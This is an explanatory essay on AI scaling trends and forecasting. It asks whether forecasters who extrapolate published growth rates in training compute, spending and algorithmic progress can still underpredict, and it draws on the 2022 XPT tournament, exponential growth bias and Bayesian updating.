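# Whether Known AI Scaling Trends Can Still Surprise Forecasters Who Extrapolate Them

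## The growth trends in AI and what it means to extrapolate them

Progress in artificial intelligence has depended heavily on a few fast-growing inputs. Each year, developers train their largest models with far more computation, spend more on it, and get more out of each operation. This growth has been steady enough that forecasters often assume it will continue at the same rate, which is called trend extrapolation. Many earlier forecasters predicted too little progress, and one explanation is that they left this growth out. Estimates of the growth rates are now public, with confidence intervals. Can forecasters who extrapolate them still be surprised?

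Forecasters who extrapolate known AI trends may still be surprised, because they have to combine several growth rates, some well measured and some little better than guesses, and then work out what a model with those inputs can do. If they were only forecasting a single quantity known to grow fivefold each year, they would have no obvious reason to find next year's value surprising.

### Compute, money and methods

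Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Scott Alexander's essay on an influential early forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI's growth, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a thousand times as much as GPT-3.

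The compute a company can put into one model depends on how much it will spend on chips and data centers, how much computing each dollar buys, and how long the training run lasts. If each of these grows by some factor a year, compute grows by the product of the three factors. For example, if spending triples and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, the company can use 4.5 times the compute in a run of the same length.

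Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. The line slopes upward, since more compute makes a better model. A new architecture or cleaner training data shifts the line to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute. If the shift is threefold, a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP can build what would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. Ho prefers the term "software progress", because much of the gain may come from better data rather than algorithms.

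Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Alexander gives an example using figures that John Crox took from Epoch in 2025. Training compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and its efficiency by a factor of 3.0, so effective compute grows by a factor of about 10.7. (The product isn't exact because the two factors are rounded.) Adding the factors instead would give 6.6, and the resulting error would be serious after only two years.

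The multiplication assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho cites experiments that compared a modern Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that pattern holds for large models, some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from old ideas becoming more effective as compute grows. In that case, a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should expect measured algorithmic progress to slow too.

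### Straight lines and doubling times

On an ordinary graph, a quantity that multiplies by five each year hugs the bottom for a while and then shoots off the top. On a logarithmic scale, equal heights stand for equal ratios, so the climb from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the climb from 10 to 100. A quantity with a constant yearly factor gains the same height every year and makes a straight line. In symbols, if the quantity starts at y₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it is

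y = y₀ × gᵗ, or equivalently log y = log y₀ + t × log g.

The second form is the equation of a straight line with slope log g. A forecaster extrapolates by fitting the line to past data and extending it.

Extrapolating an exponential trend is different from adding last year's increase again. If a quantity grew from 1 to 5 in a year, adding the same increase gives a forecast of 9 for next year, while multiplying by the same factor gives 25.

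Growth rates are often given as doubling times. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. A doubling time of 7 months means growth of about 3.3x a year, and one of 3.6 months means about 10x a year. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, which is easy to miss when both doubling times are quoted in months and look close.

Small differences in the rate also compound. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. Over five years, the low end of that range multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the high end by nearly 8,000.

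### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026. The company figures come from a November 18, 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the range for algorithmic progress comes from Ho's essay.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
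| Cost of training runs | 3.5× | 6.6 months | recent trend |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 7.6 months | recent trend |
| Algorithmic progress | 3× to 10× | 7.6 to 3.6 months | central estimates, 2024 to 2026 |

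Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the measured annual growth in training compute. The periods don't match exactly, so this is only a rough check that the figures are consistent, but it shows that most of the growth comes from companies spending more. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion about the period since 2010, over which it estimates that compute grew 4.4 times a year.

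Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Capital spending across the industry is also growing, though less steeply. The total tracked in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In February, Epoch had projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter.

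"Compute growth" can refer to quite different quantities, so it helps to check which one a forecaster means. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown 2.5 times a year, though Epoch AI notes that it was growing roughly 6 times a year in 2023. An average can also hide large changes over time. Chip performance per dollar grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then, Epoch AI found, roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 49% in the table comes from fitting a single line to both periods.

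Algorithmic progress is by far the least certain of the inputs, because nobody observes it directly. Researchers either pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell across successive models, or fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time. Both methods require knowing how much compute went into each model, which companies often don't disclose. They also require a test that stays informative for years, and few tests do. Across the studies that Ho collected, the estimates and their error bars range from about 1.1x to 300x per year.

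An influential 2024 estimate, which Ho co-wrote, was that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year. Ho's best guess is now about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, when the training that follows a model's initial phase is included. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, and attributes a factor of about 3 a year to algorithmic efficiency. Both 3 and 10 are therefore defensible, and almost all the uncertainty about effective compute comes from uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency. With training compute growing by a factor of 5 a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year under the lower estimate and 50 under the higher one.

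### Measures of what models can do

Inputs matter only for what they produce. Forecasters measure that in three main ways, each with its own scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability. Epoch AI estimates it from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Any one benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Combining many benchmarks lets Epoch AI compare models from different periods. ECI points have no natural unit, but scores can be compared with those of known models. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

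The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This trend is linear in the score itself, not in its logarithm. Ho treats the index as roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute by the same factor each year should add about the same number of points each year.

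The time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and finds the length at which the model's fitted success rate drops to 50%. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure measures human working time, not the model's, and the model fails half the tasks of that length, so one can't rely on it for them. The horizon for an 80% success rate is shorter. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubles every 7 months, which means it grows by a factor of 3.3 each year.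 Because this growth is exponential, analysts plot the horizon on a log scale, and Epoch AI takes its logarithm before comparing its trend with the ECI's.

Pretraining loss measures performance at an earlier stage, when a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model this produces is called a base model. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that pretraining loss is the measure to watch because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict,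 or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record of pretraining loss along with the argument. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes this record, which covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with a similar curve. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do for a user.

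All three measures have changed pace at least once since 2022.

### How extrapolation became routine

The forecast that Alexander's essay looks back on is the Biological Anchors report of 2020, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It tried to estimate when developers could train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning, roughly, AI as capable as people across the board. Cotra asked how much compute such a system would need, and took several guesses from biology, among them the computing capacity of the human brain. She then asked how quickly effective compute was growing. Alexander calls the last step "simple division", and on a log scale it is:

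years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

If the need exceeds the supply by 12 orders of magnitude, tenfold annual growth in supply closes the gap in 12 years and fivefold growth in about 17.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* traces its database to a report called *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. In 2022 the researchers found that the compute used for notable models had grown about 4 times a year since 2010. They repeated the analysis in 2024 with many more models and found that the trend had held, at 4 to 5 times a year. Epoch AI recommended that figure as the baseline for expectations of future growth, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. A public dashboard gathered growth rates for compute, hardware, algorithms and investment that forecasters previously had to find in separate papers. Epoch AI said the dashboard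 also labelled how uncertain each rate was.

Epoch AI now extends its capability trends in the same way. For the ECI, it fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, the last of them from June 2026, and continued it to January 1, 2027. The line reaches 170 on that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. To get the interval, the analysts refitted the line on 500 resampled versions of the scores and added the usual scatter of models around it. The interval therefore accounts for error in the estimated slope and for individual models scoring above or below the line, but not for a change in the slope itself.

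METR's 2025 time-horizon chart made this sort of forecast easy for anyone to try. Cotra's method requires an estimate of the compute needed for AGI, and there is no agreed way to make one. With the horizon chart, a reader can pick a task length that seems important, such as a month of skilled work, and extend the trend line to see when it reaches that length. The calculation leaves out chips and budgets, so the forecast won't reflect a coming change in the growth of either.

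## Two separate claims: growth will continue, and forecasters will ignore it

People who expect AI to go on outrunning forecasts usually point to how fast its inputs are growing. Their argument combines two claims:

- Growth will continue. Over the period of the forecast, a quantity such as training compute keeps growing at about its past rate.
- Forecasters will ignore it. They assume much slower growth than in the past, although they could have looked the past rate up.

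Growth could continue without forecasters ignoring it, and the reverse is also possible, because one claim is about AI and the other is about the people forecasting it. Training compute could keep growing fivefold a year while every forecaster assumes exactly that, so next year's figure would surprise none of them. Or growth could stall next year while forecasters who never looked at the trend assume that little will change, in which case they would be about right despite having neglected it.

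The popular essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* shows how easy it is to confuse the two claims. It lists the growth rates of task length, compute and algorithmic efficiency, and argues that several long-lived trends would have to stop to prevent extremely rapid economic growth. All of this supports the claim that growth will continue. But whether the world is underestimating AI also depends on the growth rates forecasters assume, which a chart of compute doesn't show.

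Someone could also reject both claims. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) says many forecasts already assume smooth exponential gains in training efficiency, which is evidence against the claim that forecasters ignore growth. It also says limits on energy or chips could slow those gains, in which case forecasters who extrapolated would overestimate them.

### How a wrong growth rate becomes a forecast error

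Add a term for chance, ε, to the straight-line equation, and let g now stand for the slope itself rather than the yearly factor. After h years,

log y = log y₀ + g × h + ε,

where ε averages zero. A forecaster who knows the present value y₀ and assumes a slope of ĝ will predict log y₀ + ĝ × h. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

log error = (g − ĝ) × h + ε.

A positive error means the forecast was too low. The growth rate affects the expected error only through its difference from the assumed rate. If ĝ equals g, the expected error is zero, whether the quantity grows by 10% a year or tenfold. If the two rates differ, the expected error on the log scale grows in proportion to the horizon, so the ratio between outcome and forecast compounds.

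Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been growing 4x a year. Two people forecast its value two years from now. One neglects the trend and assumes 1.5x a year, which gives 100 × 1.5² = 225. The other extrapolates at 4x a year and gets 100 × 4² = 1,600.

| Actual growth per year | Index after two years | Outcome ÷ neglecter's forecast (225) | Outcome ÷ extrapolator's forecast (1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
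| 2× | 400 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| 4× | 1,600 | 7.1 | 1 |
| 6× | 3,600 | 16 | 2.25 |

The neglecter's forecast is too low in every case, even when the growth factor halves to 2x a year. It would be too high only if growth fell below 1.5x a year. The extrapolator's forecast can be too high or too low.

But the neglecter comes closer than the extrapolator if growth is below about 2.4x a year. At 2x a year, for example, the neglecter misses by a factor of 1.8 and the extrapolator by a factor of 4. So a forecaster who has looked at the trend and has good reason to expect a slowdown may sensibly forecast well below it without being guilty of neglect.

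At 6x a year, both forecasts are too low, even though the extrapolator fully accounted for the trend. A single underprediction therefore doesn't show that a forecaster ignored growth. Which of the extrapolator's misses is larger also depends on the scale. In index points, the miss at 6x is larger, at 2,000 too low compared with 1,200 too high at 2x. As a ratio, the miss at 2x is larger.

The formula assumes that forecasters know the present value, and sometimes they don't. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

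If the forecasters started from the $4.7 billion figure, their median forecast implied growth of 3.4x in a year, while actual growth was about 4.8x. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast. A factor of about 1.4 came from the outdated starting figure and another 1.4 from underestimating growth. The forecasts were far too low even though many forecasters wrote that they were extrapolating growth of 2x to 3x a year.

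### What counts as a surprise

"Surprise" can mean that a result startles people, is far from the central forecast, or differs from the forecast in a predictable direction.

People can be surprised by things they predicted. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls that he had expected language models to improve fast, so his explicit beliefs had little reason to change when they did, but some part of him was still surprised when he tried the new models. He had a similar reaction to a 2023 paper in which 25 AI agents in a small simulated town held a Valentine's Day party, though he writes that a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would see something like it. Public astonishment at a new model is therefore weak evidence that forecasters were wrong, since most of the public never made a forecast and those who did may be surprised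 even when they were right.

A large miss is easier to check, because the forecast is on record. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Recent growth looked faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours and put a 20% chance on anything above about 40. Within two months, a new model had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. She now guessed that the year would end above 100 hours, more than four times her earlier median. How bad such a miss is depends on both its distance from the median and the spread the forecaster gave.

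Bias is a nonzero average error whose direction an informed observer could have guessed. The neglecter's forecast of 225 is biased because anyone who knew that the index had been growing 4x a year, and had no reason to expect a collapse, could have bet on a higher outcome. It is harder to show that Cotra's forecast was biased, because one would have to show that the information available in January already justified a forecast well above 24 hours. The claim that forecasters will always be behind on AI is a claim about bias, so examples of startled people or single large misses don't establish it.

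### Why a coherent forecaster cannot expect to revise upward

If forecasters can see the direction of their own future errors, they ought to correct them now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls the underlying rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let H be a hypothesis and E some evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

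The left side is today's probability. The right side is the average of the two probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. So the average future probability must equal the present one.

Carlsmith explains that a coherent forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision, contrary to a common misreading. In one of his examples, someone is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They give a 50% probability to an AI catastrophe if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They should expect to become more worried, since there is an 80% chance that their probability will rise to 50%. But the likely rise is 8 percentage points and the unlikely fall is 32, and 0.8 × 8 equals 0.2 × 32, so the expected change is zero.

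The rule also limits how likely a large rise in someone's probability can be. If their probability is now p, the chance that it will later be at least x times p can't exceed 1/x, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average later probability above p. Someone who gives an event a 1% chance should think it at most 10% likely that they will later give it a chance of 10% or more.

Forecasts of quantities work the same way. Take someone who forecasts 225 for the index but would admit, if asked, that it will probably quadruple again this year. In twelve months they expect to see it at 400. If they then apply their usual 1.5x, they'll forecast 600 for the year after. They can work this out today, so they have no excuse for saying 225. (The rule holds for averages. Medians, which forecasters often use for AGI dates, can drift in a predictable direction without any contradiction.)

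A forecaster can keep revising upward without having made a mistake. Suppose someone gives compute growth a 10% chance of stalling in each of the next four years. Their probability that it lasts all four years is 0.9⁴, or 66%. After one year without a stall it is 73%, then 81%, then 90%, then 100%. Four upward revisions in a row are the most likely outcome, and they are coherent because a stall at any point would have sent the probability to zero. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* makes this point against the advice to notice a trend in one's own beliefs and jump to where it is heading. A commenter adds that a steady drift can also come from counting overlapping evidence repeatedly, in which case the right correction is to move back toward the earlier estimate.

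Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI, and they think this agreement strengthens the signal. It may somewhat, but the forecasters were all watching the same few AI systems improve, so the shifts are closer to one surprise than to three. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones on her January list 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She declined to raise her other probabilities mechanically because she had picked the listed tasks partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

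A more serious qualification is that the rule tests whether forecasters are consistent, and consistent forecasters can be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, studied professional forecasts of US interest rates and government forecasts of economic growth, both of which show persistent one-sided errors. They simulated forecasters who update perfectly on each quarter's data but have to learn how the economy works. With reasonable starting beliefs, the simulated forecasters made the same kinds of errors as the real ones over a sample of about 40 years.

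Farmer and colleagues then ran simulations in which they knew the true process. When the forecasters initially believed that interest rates were less persistent than they were, the familiar errors appeared. The errors reversed direction when the initial beliefs were wrong in the opposite way, and the pattern disappeared when those beliefs were centered on the truth. The forecasters learned so slowly that after 70 years they were still far from the right answer. Given their own beliefs, their expected error was zero throughout, and only an observer who knew the true process could have predicted the bias.

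This kind of slow learning happens only under particular conditions. Farmer and colleagues note that forecasters learn the parameters quickly when fluctuations are regular and soon die away. The growth rate of training compute therefore looks fairly easy to learn, since the trend has stayed close to a straight line for over a decade. But forecasters have seen few such trends in AI begin and end, so they have much less evidence about how likely the slope is to change. If they started with a wrong estimate of that likelihood, their forecasts could be coherent and still be too low, or too high, for years.

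### The argument, premise by premise

The case that forecasters have become less prone to underprediction runs as follows:

1. Past forecasts were too low partly because forecasters neglected growth.
2. Forecasters now extrapolate growth.
3. They extrapolate the right quantity at the right rate.
4. So one source of underprediction is gone.

The conclusion is only that ignoring growth will no longer make forecasts too low. Forecasts could still be wrong for other reasons, and growth doesn't have to continue. If it stalls, forecasters who extrapolate it will predict too much, but they won't predict too little because they ignored growth. Strictly, the argument requires only that forecasters assume a growth rate that isn't too low, which is a weaker claim than the third premise.

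The claim that past forecasts were too low because forecasters neglected growth can be tested. It fails if putting the actual growth rates into those forecasts leaves them just as low, or if the forecasters' writing shows that they had accounted for growth. Cotra's 2020 report on AGI did account for it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she assumed effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, when it actually grew 10.7x. She underestimated the rate of growth rather than ignoring growth. If most past underprediction was of this kind, persuading forecasters to extrapolate will have fixed less than it seems.

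Some forecasters already extrapolate known trends, but others may not. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes algorithmic progress, investment and the cost of compute as explicit inputs and projects them forward. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a model that relates AI's speedup of coding to effective compute. But in the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%. Based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that the forecasts were too low partly because people reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extrapolating existing trends.

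A forecast implies a growth rate even if the forecaster gives no reasons. In logarithmic terms, the annual rate is the log of the forecast divided by the present value, all divided by the number of years. If an index is at 100 now, a forecast of 225 in two years implies growth of 1.5x a year. If most of a group's forecasts imply rates far below the published trend, and the group has no argument for a slowdown, then the second premise is false for that group.

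The premise about the right quantity and rate is only partly factual. Past growth in training compute can be measured, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it steady enough to extrapolate. The past rate of algorithmic progress is also a fact, but it is poorly known, and 3x and 10x a year are both defensible estimates. By the error formula, a forecaster who assumes 3x when the true rate is 10x will be too low by a factor of 11 after two years. The rate over the coming years is not yet a fact, and only later data can refute an assumption about it.

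Extrapolators have also set the rate too high. In 2018 OpenAI published an estimate that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than 11x a year. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* remembers people extrapolating that trend to training runs costing around $1 trillion by 2025, and concluding that an AI winter would follow unless AGI came first. The commenter puts the true doubling time at roughly 6 to 10 months, or 2.3x to 4x growth a year.

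Choosing the right quantity takes judgment, because it depends on the forecast's purpose. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent. Tasks it can't do at all have no trend to extend, and he expects forecasters who rely on extrapolation alone to underestimate AI's effects dramatically. He illustrates this with a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

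Even a single measure can follow different trends on different kinds of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is around 20 times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about 4 times as long. A forecaster who extended METR's trend perfectly and then multiplied by 4 would still have underestimated the time horizon on the easily checked tasks by a factor of about five.

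## Whether earlier forecasters went wrong by ignoring growth

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth, so it's plausible that AI forecasters did too. Participants in a large 2022 forecasting tournament expected spending on AI training nearly to level off, which is more direct evidence. But ignoring growth can't explain every miss. The best-known surprise of those years was on a test of competition mathematics, where extending the available trend would have produced a slightly worse forecast than the mistaken ones people made.

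### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to intuitively judge exponential growth as closer to linear than it is. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) shows that this bias can explain why people underestimate both the interest rate on a loan and the future value of an investment. Households with more of the bias borrow more and save less. *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, also by Stango and Zinman, reports a survey that asked consumers about a stream of loan payments with an implied annual rate of 50%. The typical consumer's guess was about 30 percentage points too low.

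The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria had modeled the bias in 1975, using people's attempts to continue a growing series of numbers. As *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* summarizes their model, a series y = e^(bx) grows by a factor of e^b at each step, but people continue it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb),

where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. Take a series that grows fivefold at each step, as training compute does each year. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people continue it at 5^0.2, or about 1.4x. After four steps the true series has grown 625-fold and theirs less than fourfold.

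In this model, people do account for compounding, but they badly underestimate the growth rate. More data points didn't help them. A published growth rate might, because it supplies the number they get wrong. Knowing about the bias isn't enough to remove it, since *Intuition and exponential growth* found it in highly educated participants who were aware of it. Those participants also vastly underestimated how much difference it makes to reduce growth from a high rate to a low one, though less so when the rates were given as doubling times. Someone with this bias may therefore underestimate the effect of a slowdown in AI as well as the effect of continued growth.

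This evidence concerns quick judgments by people without a spreadsheet. Forecasters with months to work and prizes to win may do better, so the growth rates in their actual forecasts are more informative.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts, argued in teams and wrote up their reasons. The organizers rewarded accuracy and good explanations. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

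By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of those 38 concerned AI capabilities: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages), and the date of AI's first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

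| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-level performance in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes in the table clearly weren't independent, since they all depended on progress in language models, so they are better read as one large surprise than as four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, but that calculation assumes independence.

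The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

This doesn't prove that forecasters should have extrapolated, because individuals also failed to beat the no-change rule, which ignores growth entirely. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that scores well on questions about nuclear weapons can therefore still be useless for forecasting language models.

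A trend rule doesn't suit all the AI questions. No AI had won an Olympiad gold medal, so there was no series to extend, and the no-change rule would have predicted no medal. MATH had a series of scores, but the forecast depended heavily on where the line started. The record rose from 6.9% in the 2021 paper that introduced the test to 50.3% in June 2022. A straight line through those two scores reaches about 85% by June 2023, when the actual record was 69.6%.

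Other contests from the same period don't show people reliably doing worse than trend lines or always underestimating progress. On Foretell, a forecasting platform run by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the crowd's mean error on the first 16 resolved questions about measurable trends was 0.34, compared with 0.56 for a projection from past data, according to CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results*. The crowd was more accurate on half the questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias toward overestimating the speed of progress.

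### What forecasters expected developers to spend

The tournament also asked about the inputs to AI, where neglect of growth is easier to detect. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, and Hadshar (2023) calculates in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that they expected the cost to double only every 8.4 years after that. For 2030, both groups expected the most expensive training run to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, according to an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

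Hadshar also compared the tournament's forecasts with the default inputs of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model from May 2023, which come from extending past trends. The tournament's ranges run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th, while Epoch's are 80% intervals.

| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
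| Yearly growth in that spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 1.2× to 1.6× | 1.4× to 1.7× | 1.6× to 4.5× |

The spending ranges don't overlap. Epoch now estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year, or 250%, so its 2023 range looks low too. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because their growth rates are averages over 26 years and have to allow for a slowdown at some point. If spending kept growing at 91% a year, $60 million in 2023 would become more than $2 quadrillion by 2050.

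The forecasts for 2030 are harder to excuse. Even the top of the range, $180 million, implies that spending would grow by only about 30% a year from the superforecasters' 2024 figure, or about 20% a year from the experts'. At 3.5x a year, spending would grow from $60 million to $180 million in less than a year.

The low forecast for 2024 seems to have a different cause. Some teams believed that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years. If that was the superforecasters' starting point in October 2022, their forecast of $35 million by the end of 2024 assumed substantial growth, roughly 1.8x a year. Much of the error came from the starting figure, since Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Similarly, Hadshar found that some forecasters had used outdated data on chip prices and unknowingly predicted future prices higher than those at the time.

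The teams' written explanations show clear growth neglect in some forecasts. Low forecasts tended to "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier", in one team's words. But other forecasters had looked at a published trend and rejected it. One team calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion to be on trend, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. It also calculated that the trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets.

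The forecasters were right to reject the trend line from OpenAI's 2018 estimate of compute growth, which was much too steep. Their mistake was to replace it with a nearly flat line, when newer analysis suggested that compute was doubling about every six months. They expected a slowdown partly because of cost-cutting at Meta and Google and a shortage of text to train on. Those were real considerations in October 2022, but a tech downturn is a poor reason to expect slow growth until 2050.

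Discussion may have made the experts' spending forecasts worse. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence essay, citing the tournament's full report, points out that the experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the two groups talked. Faster growth was foreseeable, since Cotra's 2020 report had assumed a $1 billion training run by 2025, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges her spending forecast to have been pretty close.

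Forecasters neglected growth less when predicting algorithmic progress. They were asked about the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard, which had fallen 44-fold in seven years. One team reported that most of its members assumed that pace would continue. Across the tournament, though, pure extrapolation gave forecasts above the median, so at least half the forecasters expected a slowdown. One team argued that such growth is "very hard to sustain" and usually reverts to the mean. The superforecasters still expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, although a narrow task like image classification is easier to improve on than AI in general.

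### Would a trend line have predicted the MATH jump?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through the platform Hypermind of AI's scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was nearly 68%. Steinhardt (2023) recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that both results fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions.

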